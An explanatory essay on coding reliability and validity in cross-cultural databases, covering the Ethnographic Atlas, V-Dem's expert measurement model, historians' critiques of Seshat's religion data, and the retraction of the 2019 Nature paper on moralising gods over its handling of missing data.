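Readers usually cannot tell whether any of this has happened. Conry-Murray and colleagues examined 200 articles in leading psychology journals that relied on human coding. Of these, 79 per cent gave an agreement statistic, but only 36 per cent provided a coding manual, and 23 per cent provided one with enough detail.

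### Agreement and truth

Validity is the degree to which a code matches the facts, however well coders agree on it. Some rules improve reliability but reduce validity. Suppose a codebook requires coders to enter "no" for physical harm whenever a report does not mention an injury. Coders will find this rule easy to follow and agree almost perfectly, but when someone was injured and the journalist missed it, the database will wrongly record no physical harm.

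Low agreement is also a problem for validity, because if two people give different codes to a case with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. High agreement means few such conflicts, but both coders could still be making the same mistake. Comparing their codes with an acknowledged expert's is a partial safeguard, since it may reveal a shared misunderstanding. A stronger test requires evidence that the coders never saw.

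Such evidence is hard to find for past societies, but Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021) found some for the Ethnographic Atlas in *Tabulated nonsense?* (The title is an insult that the anthropologist Edmund Leach aimed at this kind of data in 1964.) They used household surveys from 43 developing countries between 1986 and 2016. They matched about 790,000 respondents, all women, by language to 317 Atlas societies from which they probably descend. They looked for every survey question with a counterpart in the Atlas and found twelve, on topics such as polygyny, livestock and how long couples abstain from sex after a birth.

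For all eleven social and economic traits, what these women reported was positively associated with Murdock's codes in the Atlas, and nine of the associations were statistically significant. This would be unlikely if the codes were nonsense. The twelfth comparison was geographical, and found that the typical respondent lived 168 kilometres from the centre of her ancestral homeland as recorded in the Atlas.

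Most of the effects are modest. An increase of one standard deviation in a society's polygyny code is associated with an increase of 2.1 percentage points in the chance that a woman lives in a polygynous marriage today, against an average of 29 per cent. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound on how informative the Atlas is, because the societies have changed a great deal since the ethnographers visited. That is reasonable as long as the changes mainly blurred the old differences between societies.

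The two failures were breastfeeding and dependence on agriculture. Male ethnographers may have known little about breastfeeding, or the practice may have changed. For agriculture, the survey recorded only whether a household owned farmland, which is a poor measure of a society's dependence on farming. A disappointing result may therefore reflect weak outside evidence rather than bad coding. The association for the importance of female virginity was significant but tiny, perhaps because about 93 per cent of respondents said it was important, which left little variation to predict.

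This is good evidence that the Atlas contains real information, and an agreement score could not have provided it, because Murdock did most of the coding himself. It doesn't show that any particular code is right. If he had overstated polygyny by the same amount everywhere, the association would be just as strong. The results on domestic violence, the preference for sons and the age gap between spouses also rest on fewer than 25 societies each.

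### Modelling the disagreement

Many questions have no outside evidence to settle them, and experts may have good reasons to disagree. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks how free each country's citizens were from political killings in a given year, on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). Experts can't look up the answer, because governments hide such killings. More than 5,000 experts have contributed to V-Dem's data on 182 countries. The project aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country and year, and each expert works alone (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*).

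V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate where its experts' differences come from, rather than asking the experts to settle them. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model assumes that each country has a true position on a continuous scale each year, and that each expert perceives this position with some random error. The expert then turns the perception into a code using personal thresholds, such as how few killings there must be for a 4 rather than a 3.

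For example, suppose a country's true position is 1.0 and two experts both make errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lenient expert gives a 4 to anything they judge to be above 0.8, and the strict one to anything they judge to be above 1.4. The lenient expert will code the country as 4 about 66 per cent of the time, and the strict one about 21 per cent, even though they differ only in how they use the scale. A simple average of codes would go up or down depending on which expert was available.

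The model estimates thresholds from patterns in the codes. If one expert consistently gives codes a step below those of colleagues who coded the same years, that expert is probably strict. Comparisons between countries are harder, because most experts know only one country. About 600 of them have therefore coded at least one more, and V-Dem also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone who reads a vignette has the same information, so differences in the ratings help to reveal differences in thresholds.

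The model also estimates each expert's reliability by measuring how far their codes differ from their colleagues' after adjusting for thresholds, and it gives unreliable experts less weight. V-Dem publishes the result with a range that has a 68 per cent probability of containing the true value. The range is wide when there are few experts or when they disagree. In the Dutch data on political killings, the model clearly separates the years of Nazi occupation from the rest of the century, whereas simple averages have such wide margins of error that the estimates for the two periods overlap.

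Pemstein and colleagues also avoid counting the same agreement many times. Several northern European countries have top marks from every expert for decades. If the model treated each year as a new test, the experts would appear extraordinarily reliable, so it treats any stretch in which nobody changes a code as one observation. Anyone who calculates kappa on Seshat's data should take similar care, because a polity's codes often carry over from one century to the next.

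The model cannot correct errors that all the experts share, because it assumes that, apart from their thresholds, they are right on average. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, V-Dem will publish a narrow range around the wrong answer. In *What Makes Experts Reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2018) warn that experts who are reliable in this sense are not necessarily accurate. For example, the only expert who knew of a secret massacre would look unreliable. But the study also found, reassuringly, that across six variables confident and attentive experts tended to be more reliable, and the model did not seem to penalise women.

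V-Dem is also weak on provenance. As the political scientist Seraphine Maerz points out, its experts give their scores without recording the facts behind them. Their names are confidential because some live under repressive governments. An outsider can download every expert's codes but can't trace a code to a page in a book, as they can with the better Seshat records.

### When there are too few coders

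V-Dem's method assumes at least five coders for each case from 1900 onwards. The project has not kept that many for some countries and questions, and V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* warn that estimates have sometimes shifted significantly, most likely because experts left rather than because the country changed. For the years before 1900, usually only one expert codes each country. To compensate, V-Dem has these historians rate vignettes and code about twenty later years that other experts have also coded. About a third of them also coded three more countries. The pre-1900 estimates are still much less certain.

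An AI incident database with one or two editors per incident would be worse off. On a five-point severity scale, the model has to estimate four thresholds and a reliability score for every coder. If a volunteer has coded ten incidents that nobody else has coded, and rated most of them as severe, the model cannot distinguish a low threshold for "severe" from a set of incidents that really were severe. The published range would then mostly reflect the model's starting assumptions. The database would need several coders on each incident, or at least a common set of incidents that everyone codes.

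Most factual questions do not need such a model. At V-Dem, research assistants answer the questions that can be looked up in published sources. For several of these variables, teams at different institutions independently coded the years 1900 to 1920, then checked the mismatches to find out who was wrong.

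## What did historians find wrong with Seshat's coding of religion?

Seshat had no comparable check on its religion codes when Harvey Whitehouse and other members of the project used them for a paper in *Nature* in March 2019. "Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods Throughout World History" used data on 414 societies to test the Big Gods theory. According to this theory, belief in gods who care about human morality made strangers more willing to cooperate, and so helped large societies form. Whitehouse's team found that large societies tended to form before belief in moralising gods appeared.

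*Big Data in World History* (2019), a post on the ancient-history blog Book and Sword, notes that two critiques of Whitehouse et al. (2019) appeared within six weeks. Beheim, Norenzayan and colleagues (2019) praised the creation of Seshat but criticized the paper's analysis, above all for treating unknown codes as absences. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues objected to the data itself. They looked only at the variables on religion and ritual, so their findings may not hold for irrigation or warfare.

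The sixteen critics were historians, archaeologists and analysts affiliated with the Database of Religious History (DRH). Edward Slingerland, who heads the DRH, had also co-written a 2016 article in favour of the Big Gods theory. Whitehouse and Francois, in *A bad time for (some) theories but a good time for history?*, suggested that the rival project "may hope to catch up if only we can be slowed down". Neither side was neutral, since Whitehouse and Francois had a paper in *Nature* to defend. But most of the charges concern which sources the coders cited and whose names were on a website, which outsiders could look up.

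Seshat's researchers responded on blogs that spring and in a 2020 journal article, published in the same issue as the final version of the critique by Slingerland and colleagues. In *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues attributed the criticisms to misunderstanding or misrepresentation of Seshat's methods, and maintained that none of them called the main findings into question. This defense is fair for some of the criticisms.

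### Who vetted the codes

The *Nature* paper describes Seshat's usual procedure, with a further expert review after a second team of assistants had checked the codes. The authors wrote that the data on religion and ritual had required experts' input "every step of the way".

Slingerland and colleagues looked for the experts' names on the website that held the paper's data. A named expert had vetted both the religion and the ritual variables for 13 per cent of polities, and one of the two sets for another 24 per cent. For the remaining 63 per cent, the site listed no experts.

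When the critics asked about this, Seshat's researchers replied that the site had been inaccurate at the time of publication. They added more experts' names and changed many of the existing credits. They conceded that their record of the vetting was wrong, but not that the vetting was missing, and an outsider cannot tell which was the case.

Some of the new credits are identically worded notes that an expert "verified key data regarding earliest appearance of moralizing gods/doctrinal rituals". In certain areas, this note appears at the top of every polity's entry. The critics object that it can logically apply only to the polity where the belief or ritual first appeared. That is slightly too strict, since verifying a first appearance also requires considering earlier polities. But it doesn't require considering later ones, and their entries have the note too.

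Vesna Wallace, a scholar of Buddhism, had the most credits of any expert. The version that *Nature*'s reviewers saw listed her as having vetted 49 polities in seven areas, from Mongolia to Cambodia and from 1400 BCE to the twentieth century. When the critics contacted her, she said she had taken no part in coding, vetting or recommending sources, and that most of the areas lay outside her expertise. By her account, she had attended a basic information session and discussed one or two points about Buddhism with one of the paper's authors.

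Other documents suggest a longer association. A photograph in Turchin (2018) shows Wallace at a Seshat workshop in Oxford in December 2017. The 2020 reply cites a 2017 blog post in which five experts, including Wallace, reflect on working with the project. Turchin and colleagues list her as a co-author of their introduction to Seshat, and Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues list her as a co-author of a later article on the Big Gods theory. Her connection to the project was therefore real and seems to have continued after the dispute, but none of this shows that she vetted 49 polities. Seshat's researchers in effect withdrew that claim after the critics wrote to them on 25 March 2019, replacing it with the weaker note about earliest appearances.

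The two groups had argued about vetting before. In a 2018 paper, Seshat's researchers wrote in the main text that experts had vetted all the codes, but in the supplement they wrote only that experts had done so "when possible" or "when necessary". Slingerland and colleagues suggested a correction, which Seshat's researchers declined to make.

Experts did work on Seshat. Specialists in Egypt, Greek religion, China and the Andes co-wrote the 2020 reply. Book and Sword, whose author belonged to neither project, examined the entries for Susiana (in south-western Iran) and Sogdiana (in Central Asia) under the Achaemenid Empire. For these entries, an expert had vetted only the codes on moralising gods. The background essay was a patchwork of quotations, some about places as far away as Egypt.

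### Few disagreements, and few people to disagree

The supplement to the *Nature* paper lists 506 cases in which experts disagreed, or 1.1 per cent of the data. Slingerland and colleagues attribute this low rate to limited sourcing rather than to consensus among historians of religion. In the vast majority of cases, they write, one assistant had relied on one publication or one expert, so there was no second opinion to record.

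Seshat counted 506 disagreements between experts but not the codes on which at least two experts gave an opinion, so nobody can say how often experts disagreed when they had the chance. That many disagreements would be alarming across 600 such codes, but surprisingly few across all 46,000 or so.

The critics then compared Seshat's codes with the DRH, where experts had written or vetted the entries. They checked five variables on religion and ritual for 12 Chinese polities, from the Late Shang to the Late Tang. Fewer than a third of the 60 codes matched.

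In the body of the critique, they write that these codes "agreed" with the DRH, but in the appendix they call them "correct", which is a stronger claim. Turchin objected that Slingerland counts every difference between the databases as an error by Seshat. The objection is sound, since a mismatch doesn't show which database is wrong. Both may be right, because DRH experts usually describe a religious group, a place or a text, while Seshat's assistants describe a polity.

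The 60 codes are also not independent tests. One bad decision that an assistant copies into six polities counts as six mismatches, and the critics found a great deal of copying.

### Data pasting

Slingerland and colleagues call it "data pasting" when a coder copies a code and its justification from one polity into later ones in the same area, without new evidence that it still applies. Seshat coded five variables for 22 polities in China's Middle Yellow River Valley, but the critics found only 16 independent observations behind the resulting 110 data points.

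One of the 16 was a remark by Connie Cook, an expert on early China, about "60 day intervals between rituals". Cook later told Slingerland that this referred to a Shang dynasty practice. The remark was missing from the Late Shang record, but the assistants had used it to code the frequency of rituals for every polity from the Western Zhou, which followed the Shang, to the end of the Ming in the seventeenth century, a span of nearly 2,800 years.

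Another came from Barend ter Haar, a specialist in late imperial China and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, who had told Seshat that little is known about how the Chinese related to their gods before Buddhism arrived. Based on this, the assistants coded supernatural punishment as "unknown" from the Western Zhou to the Eastern Han, more than a thousand years. Slingerland calls the statement "frankly absurd", because the period produced treatises on the subject, such as the *Mozi*. The codes also seem inconsistent with another Seshat code, which has a moralising high god appearing in the Western Zhou.

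Savage (2019), in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, answered that the codes for ritual frequency in China after the Shang had no effect on any of the paper's analyses. This is a good defence of the paper, because its main test depended on when moralising gods first appeared in each area, and codes copied into later centuries could not change that date. It is a weaker defence of the database, because someone studying ritual could download the same codes and mistake the copying for evidence that the custom had stayed the same.

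Copying doesn't always give the wrong answer. Every religion and ritual entry for Latium, the area around Rome, was identical from 312 to 1527 and matched those for the Eastern Roman Empire. The entries on high gods and supernatural punishment all relied on three quotations from two encyclopedias. The critics rightly complain that this hides the schism between the eastern and western churches and many heresies, but Christians on both sides believed in a God who cared about morality, so the copied code is right for that variable.

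The same habit led to a serious error in the coding of ritual. Seshat's assistants coded ordinary Christians in Latium as taking part in rituals daily from 568 to the Renaissance, because a historian had written that priests celebrated masses with "mind-boggling regularity". But priests could celebrate mass without most of the parish present, and the Church did not require people to confess even once a year until 1215. Whether an old observation still holds depends on the variable, so a coder who carries one forward should explain why and tag the code as inferred.

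The critics also checked the "high gods" variable across the whole database and found 50 distinct justifications for 298 polities. Of those polities, 106 were coded "unknown" and had no source, so the 50 justifications covered at most 192 polities, an average of nearly four each rather than six. The "unknown" codes are also a problem, because a reader cannot tell whether an assistant searched and found nothing or never searched.

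### Data filling

The critics use the term "data filling" for citing a general work as evidence about a particular place and time. For example, an assistant coding religion under the late Qing dynasty cited *Buddhism: A Very Short Introduction* on how laypeople earn merit by giving food to monks on their daily alms round. According to the critics, Qing China had no daily alms rounds. For eleventh-century Cambodia, an assistant cited a passage about India in the fifth century BCE from an introduction to Hinduism.

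Some of the worst examples come from Susiana. For three periods between 3800 and 2251 BCE, the assistants supported a code on religious complexity with a quotation from a history of mathematics about the invention of writing in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk. The quotation has nothing to do with religion. It could have helped with the variable on tokens, which the assistants had coded as unclear. For the Akkadian period in the late third millennium BCE, they took the frequency of rituals from a source on the Seleucids, who ruled about two thousand years later.

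A general book can still lead to the right code. Brenton Sullivan, who wrote the appendix's section on Mongolia, grants that some of the moral teachings in a Buddhism textbook surely applied to the Zunghars, a people of Inner Asia. But the textbook is evidence of Buddhist doctrine, whereas a Seshat code is meant to describe a society. A coder who has only the textbook should state that they are inferring that people in that society followed the doctrine.

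Seshat's blog posts do not defend its handling of alms rounds or the history of mathematics. The 2020 reply's complaint about misunderstandings is more justified for two other criticisms. Sullivan objects that the record for the late Qing, which Seshat links to Mongolia's Orkhon Valley, barely mentions Mongolia. But Seshat codes each polity as a whole, so a record for the Qing Empire should be mostly about China. The critics also object that Seshat's periods of 100 to 300 years hide gradual change. Turchin answers that coders can date any change within a period, and the critics' appendix includes an example from Japan, where the code for writing changes from "absent" to "present" partway through a period.

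The preprint also contains careless errors. The critics date the Late Shang to 1800 BCE, more than 500 years too early, and place the Orkhon Valley in Xinjiang. They put southern Mesopotamia about 700 kilometres from Susiana, though Uruk is less than 300 kilometres from Susa. They also left two hash signs in place of the number of similar errors they had found. These mistakes don't make Seshat's citations any better, but they show that experts can make careless mistakes too.

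### The gods of the Late Shang

The two sides argued in most detail about the Late Shang (1250 to 1045 BCE). The dynasty mattered because it left plenty of writing. Without writing, it is very hard to know whether people thought their gods cared about morality, so a society with abundant texts and no moralising god is much better evidence that such gods came late.

Seshat's coders marked moralising gods as absent for the Late Shang and present for the Western Zhou. They followed Robert Eno, who had studied the oracle bone inscriptions that provide most of the evidence for Shang religion. In these texts the high god, Di, controls rain, thunder and disasters, and can support or ruin a military campaign. Kings tried to win Di over with sacrifices. Eno found no hint that Di's approval depended on anything except "the arbitrary inclinations of the Powers". By contrast, in a Western Zhou inscription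 from 998 BCE, a king claims that the Shang lost the Mandate of Heaven through drunkenness and bad government.

Slingerland and colleagues call Eno's view a minority one. The DRH has three entries on the Shang, and those by David Keightley and Lothar von Falkenhausen contradict Eno's. The critics proposed changing Seshat's code to 1, for "present", or entering it as 0.66 to reflect two votes out of three.

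Turchin looked up von Falkenhausen's entry in the DRH, which includes a question on whether there was supernatural monitoring of "prosocial norm adherence", meaning whether people followed norms that benefit others. Von Falkenhausen answered with a single "yes", without explanation, for the whole period from 1750 to 850 BCE. That period begins during the Erlitou culture, which left no records that could reveal its religion, and ends about two centuries into the Western Zhou. Seshat divides the same period into four phases and gives a paragraph and a reference for the change between the Shang and the Zhou.

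This is a strong objection to the 0.66, because von Falkenhausen may have been thinking mainly of the Zhou. If so, opinion on the Late Shang is split one to one. But Turchin never addresses Keightley's DRH entry. He cites Keightley's work as a source of Shang inscriptions about capricious gods, which makes it more puzzling that Keightley's entry contradicts Eno's.

The experts may not have disagreed about the Shang. Suppose the Shang believed that dead ancestors punished disloyal relatives, but that Di cared only about sacrifices. An expert could then correctly answer "yes" to the DRH's question about supernatural monitoring, and a Seshat coder could correctly mark a moralising high god as absent. In a comment on Turchin's post, Connor Wood goes further and argues that all gods are moralising, since even the Aztec gods demanded sacrifice as a duty. Wood would rather code which kinds of behaviour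 each god cared about, and coders would probably find that easier to agree on.

Neither database handled the case well. By Seshat's own rule, its coders should have entered both "absent" and "present", but Turchin saw no reason to change anything. The DRH recorded the disagreement but, at least for von Falkenhausen, not the reasons. Readers can dispute Seshat's paragraph about Eno much more easily than a "yes" with no explanation.

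The critics claimed that recoding the Late Shang would "seriously undermine" the paper's conclusion. Savage recoded it and found that social complexity in the area still grew significantly faster before moralising gods appeared than after. On Seshat's scale of complexity, the Late Shang scored 0.70 and the Western Zhou 0.71, both well above the 0.6 that the paper used to define a "megasociety". Turchin adds that the area already had a state of at least a million people in the Erligang period, before the Late Shang. So even if the critics were right about the code, correcting it does not undermine the paper's conclusion for China, unless moralising gods appeared even earlier, in a period without usable texts.

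Slingerland replied in the comments that such arguments over single codes missed the important charges, which concerned vetting, pasting and filling across the whole database. Slingerland also called Seshat's material on early China "pretty good", and one of the few areas where the coders cited relevant research. That is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where Slingerland wrote that the assistant had done "absolutely no research" for the codes on supernatural punishment in China.

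The critics had a better example in Susiana, where Seshat's coders had marked the high god of the Akkadian period as active in human affairs but indifferent to morality. The coders recorded no moralising god there until the Achaemenid Empire, almost two thousand years later. The critics point to temple hymns attributed to Enheduana, the daughter of the first Akkadian king, which mention the sun god Shamash's power to judge the whole population. Akkadian royal inscriptions also call on Shamash to curse anyone who damages them, and enforcing curses counts as moralising under Seshat's own definition. The paper was testing when moralising gods first appeared, and this correction would move that date in Susiana by far more than the dispute over the Shang could move it there. Seshat's blog posts that spring did not answer this criticism.

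### A frozen copy that changed

The *Nature* paper described the version of the dataset it analysed as "frozen". The critics took this to include the website Seshat had set up for the journal's reviewers and the press, but Seshat's researchers edited that site after publication. The critics had saved a copy on 13 March, a week before the paper came out, and offered Seshat their screenshots in case it needed help restoring the original.

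The critics describe changes to the vetting credits, not to the codes themselves. The data and program were on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so other researchers could still rerun the analysis, and Beheim and colleagues did. But Seshat's site no longer showed whom it had originally credited with checking the codes.

Even the codes came in more than one version. Rachel Spicer, one of the critics, compared the paper's supplementary table with the website and the GitHub file, and found that they disagreed about when some societies had written records:

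| Society | Supplementary table | Website | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiongnu, Mongolia (209–60 BCE) | present | absent | present and absent |
| Mauryan Empire, southern India (300–206 BCE) | present | polity missing | present |
| Kofun period, Japan (250–540 CE) | present | absent to 399, both codes to 449, then present | same, but "inferred absent" to 399 |

The Xiongnu row reflects a real historical question about whether the elite's attempt to introduce writing succeeded, and only the GitHub file has both answers. The Mauryan row looks more like a technical fault. In both cases, anyone checking the paper first had to work out which copy it had used.

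Seshat's researchers were right to correct credits they knew were wrong, but they should have kept the old site online beside the corrected one, with a list of the changes. Whitehouse and Francois stressed that all the data and methods were public, which does not answer the complaint that the public copy had changed. Neither the other blog posts nor the summary of the 2020 reply addresses that complaint.

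### Later concessions

In *On Testing Theories in History*, Turchin later called the project's first test of the Big Gods theory "admittedly flawed". By then the team had redesigned its data collection, gathered more and better-supported data, and published a new test along with seven commentaries. Turchin does not say which criticisms prompted the redesign, but much of what the critics had asked for was better support for the codes. Providing it went further than the 2020 reply, which had conceded nothing of substance.

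Three more scholars criticised the 2019 *Nature* paper in 2022. One, Franziska Naether, reviewed Seshat's data on ancient Egypt and the Roman Empire. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Seshat's researchers replied that their critics had misread the database, which is an evolving set of information for specific research questions, not a general encyclopedia. That helps to explain the errors in the ritual codes for China, which the *Nature* paper did not need. Those errors did not affect the paper's results, but a researcher using Seshat's codes for a new question should expect to check them again.

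## How did missing data lead to a retraction?

The 2019 *Nature* paper's authors retracted it because their scripts had counted societies as lacking moralising gods when nobody knew whether they had any. The historians' complaints about vetting and copied codes did not lead to the retraction.

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François et al., 2019) claimed that moralising gods tend to appear only after a society has grown to around a million people. The paper scored each society's complexity from 0 to 1, with an early culture in Illinois at the bottom and Qing China at the top, and a score of 0.6 corresponds to roughly a million people. Twelve regions had complexity data from both before and after moralising gods appeared, and in ten of them the gods appeared within a century of the region passing 0.6.

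They also compared how fast complexity grew before and after the gods first appeared in each region, looking at one century on either side, then two, and so on up to 2,000 years. On average, complexity grew more than five times as fast before the gods appeared as afterwards. The Big Gods theory predicts the reverse, because gods who helped strangers cooperate should have sped up growth.

### From "unknown" to "absent"

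This analysis used 801 observations, each covering one region in one century. In a critique published in *Nature* in 2021, *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues found that Seshat's coders had marked 490 of the observations, or 61 per cent, as "unknown" or "suspected unknown". In the preprint of that critique, *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies* (2019), they counted only 12 known absences of moralising gods. The other 299 observations were presences, so when the coders knew whether a region had moralising gods, it nearly always did.

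The scripts then turned every unknown into a zero, the value for "absent", which raised the number of absences from 12 to 502. Beheim and colleagues found the instruction that did this at line 39 of the code for the before-and-after comparison and at line 48 of the code for a regression that tested whether moralising gods and complexity are associated.

Take Latium, where the first evidence of moralising gods is a Roman belief, from about 500 BCE, that the gods punished oath-breakers:

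| | 1500 to 600 BCE (ten observations) | 500 BCE | 400 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshat's code | unknown in all ten | present | present |
| Value in the analysis | absent in all ten | present | present |

The top row shows a society where nobody knows when belief in moralising gods began, and the bottom row shows one that had no such gods for a thousand years and then acquired them. Of the 12 regions, only China's Middle Yellow River Valley had a known absence of moralising gods before they first appeared, and that absence was the Late Shang code that Turchin and Slingerland argued about.

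Whitehouse and colleagues did not mention the conversion in the paper. They did explain that they filled gaps in the complexity data by generating 20 plausible versions and averaging the results, so a reader could easily have assumed that they had treated the gaps about gods with similar care. They came closest to disclosing the conversion in their definition of one variable, which has a category for high gods that are "absent or not reported".

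Savage, who ran the analysis, wrote in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the conversion affected only the regression, but line 39 suggests that it also affected the before-and-after comparison. Even without that line, the comparison would have had much the same problem, because dating the gods' arrival to the first "present" treats the earlier centuries as absences.

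### Dating a belief by its first document

Archaeologists can find the houses, fields and roads of a large population, but a belief about what the gods punish usually leaves no recognisable evidence until somebody writes it down. The text then has to survive, a scholar has to interpret it, and a Seshat researcher has to find the scholar's work. Beheim and colleagues point out that each step can make a belief look younger than it is, which they call "forward bias".

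In the 2019 data, moralising gods first appear in Hawai'i when Europeans arrive and start writing about Hawaiian religion. Studies of Polynesian peoples suggest that Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing well before that, but Hawai'i's population history is well known from archaeology. The data therefore place a complex society before moralising gods, and would do so even if the belief in such gods came first.

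Whitehouse and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They noted that writing preceded moralising gods in nine of the 12 regions, by an average of 400 years, which should have given people enough time to record any earlier belief in such gods. Beheim and colleagues answered that two regions, Susiana and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, distort this average, and that in the other ten moralising gods appear soon after the first writing. The long gap in the Kachi Plain is itself doubtful, since writing appeared there around 2500 BCE, vanished from the record, and returned only in 300 BCE, at the same time as moralising gods.

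Converting missing data to absences mattered most for small societies. Of the 390 observations with complexity scores below 0.4, 382 had no data on moralising gods. After the scripts recoded these as absences, the regression implied that only about 2 per cent of societies with below-median complexity would have such gods. By contrast, in one database of Austronesian societies, 27 of the 74 with simple political systems (36 per cent) had them.

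### Other ways to treat an unknown

Beheim and colleagues reran the regression once with the unknowns left out, once with them filled in by sampling from the known codes, and once with presence and absence treated as equally likely. Each time, the model predicted that societies at the bottom of the complexity scale were about as likely to have moralising gods as the original model had predicted for societies at 0.6. The new models also put the gods' arrival some 600 to 1,400 years before their first appearance in Seshat.

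This is good evidence that the million-person threshold came from the conversion, but poor evidence that small early societies had moralising gods. About 96 per cent of the known codes are "present", so a model that uses only those codes will predict moralising gods almost everywhere, and using them to fill the gaps will mostly add more presences. The societies with known codes also had 3.9 million people on average, compared with about 7,000 for the rest, so a model has very little data on moralising gods in small societies. Beheim and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about this. They put the claim that moralising gods "precede complex societies" in the title of their preprint, but dropped it from the title in 2021.

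### Moving the gods by a century

To test the before-and-after comparison, Beheim and colleagues moved the gods' first appearance back by 100 years, the smallest time step in the data. They looked at up to seven centuries on either side. In the table, a negative t-value means that complexity grew faster before the gods appeared than after, and a positive one means the reverse. By the usual standard, values between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

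| Regions | First appearance of moralising gods | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | as recorded | −4.87 |
| All 12 | 100 years earlier | 3.44 |
| Six without conquest or mission | as recorded | −1.34 |
| Six without conquest or mission | 100 years earlier | −0.46 |
| Six without conquest or mission | 300 years earlier | 2.71 |

The result for all 12 regions reverses because Seshat codes each polity as a whole, even an empire that has only just conquered the region. The recorded population for the Deccan in India therefore rises from 20,000 in 400 BCE to 18 million a century later, when an empire took it over, and falls back to 20,000 a century after that. The empire and its moralising gods arrived together, but the test counts the jump in complexity as growth before the gods. Moving the gods' arrival date back a century makes the same jump count as growth after them.

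Savage objected that the earlier date is impossible in six of the regions, because conquerors or missionaries brought moralising gods there at a known time. The earlier date would put Buddhism in Japan a century before anyone took it there. This is a good objection to the 3.44 figure, but it also undermines the original figure of −4.87. The conquest of the Deccan doesn't test whether moralising gods help a society to grow, because the growth had happened elsewhere.

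The two sides still disagreed about the six regions without conquest or mission. Savage found that the gods would have to be at least 500 years older than their first record to reverse the result in three of the six. Beheim and colleagues found no clear difference in growth even with the recorded dates. The results probably differ partly because Savage used windows of up to 2,000 years and Beheim and colleagues used 700. Removing half the regions also makes any real difference harder to detect.

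Neither set of t-values is very reliable. The 3.44 comes from 84 comparisons, seven overlapping windows for each of 12 regions, which the test treats as independent. Beheim and colleagues criticized the original method for this in their preprint, before using the same method to reverse the original result.

Whitehouse and colleagues had run 16 robustness checks. All of them supported the paper, but none changed how it treated the unknowns. One check varied the date of the gods' appearance by picking a random point in the lifetime of the polity where they were first recorded. But in 11 of the 12 regions the original date was already in that polity's first century, so the check could do little except move the date later.

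### When silence is evidence

When the critics wrote to ask about the conversion, the authors replied that, given the nature of the historical record, they could treat moralising gods as absent if there was no evidence of them. Historians do argue from silence, and whether they are right to depends on how likely the record would be to mention the gods if people had believed in them.

Suppose a coder initially gives a society a 50 per cent chance of having had moralising gods. If the society left many religious texts, with a 90 per cent chance of mentioning any such gods, finding no mention lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If it left no texts, the coder would find no mention either way, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. Likewise, a lack of reports about some kind of AI harm is not evidence that the harm didn't occur if nobody was in a position to report it.

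The source also has to be fair. The Ethnographic Atlas codes the Abipón of Paraguay as having no high god, based partly on the account of a missionary who thought them too "slow, dull, and stupid" to conceive of one.

Beheim and colleagues agree with Seshat's researchers that a coder can infer absence from a detailed account of a society's religion that does not mention moralising gods. *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), the Seshat researchers' new test, adds a rule for earlier periods. If good evidence shows that a belief was absent at one date, coders may infer that it was absent earlier too, as long as there are no signs of conquest, migration or close contact with another culture in between. The researchers argue that culture usually changes slowly without such shocks, and their data show that societies seldom lose moralising beliefs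 once they have them.

The rule is reasonable, but it must start from a known absence, and only one of the 12 regions in the 2019 data had a known absence before the gods appeared. The claim that societies seldom lose these beliefs is also hard to check for periods without writing, because coders have no written record of beliefs appearing or disappearing.

### The retraction

Beheim and colleagues submitted their critique in May 2019, and *Nature* accepted it 21 months later. The original authors retracted their paper in July 2021. By then other publications had cited it 49 times, according to Retraction Watch (2021), a site that reports on withdrawn research. A spokesperson for *Nature* attributed the delay to peer review, revisions and the added complication of a retraction.

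In the retraction notice, the authors accepted that they should have labelled moralising gods "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the dataset, instead of labelling them "unknown" and converting the unknowns to zeros during the analysis. They thought many of the zeros were correct, so they still disagreed with their critics, who accepted the "unknown" labels but objected to the zeros. They maintained that their revised data still strongly supported the original conclusions, but said the analyses had changed enough to warrant a retraction.

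Bret Beheim told Retraction Watch that the objection had been more to the lack of transparency about how much data was missing than to the conclusion.

### The retake

Seshat's researchers published two new tests. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues presented a "retake" of the retracted paper. They corrected the errors in coding and missing data, expanded the database and used a more direct statistical method. They again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before Big Gods, and that Big Gods did not contribute to those increases.

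In a companion test, Turchin and colleagues looked for other causes. They replaced the old yes-or-no variable with a score built from seven features, such as whether punishment is certain and whether it applies to rulers. A religion with all seven scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score, so one with four features scores 0.125. On average, the score rose from low to high about 300 years after a region's society reached roughly 200,000 people. Cavalry, other military technology and productive farming predicted both complexity and moralising religion, which did not predict each other. These main results held when the researchers left out the uncertain observations instead of inferring them.

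That rerun addresses the error in the 2019 paper, but the 300-year gap is between complexity and a much more demanding kind of religion than the 2019 paper used. On average, the first trace of any of the seven features came about 1,000 years before morality became a religion's main concern, though the median was 450 years. If that first trace is enough to count, moralising beliefs may well have come before complexity in many places. Turchin and colleagues tested whether moralising beliefs, by this looser standard, caused complexity and found no significant effect, which is better evidence against the Big Gods theory than the order of the dates.

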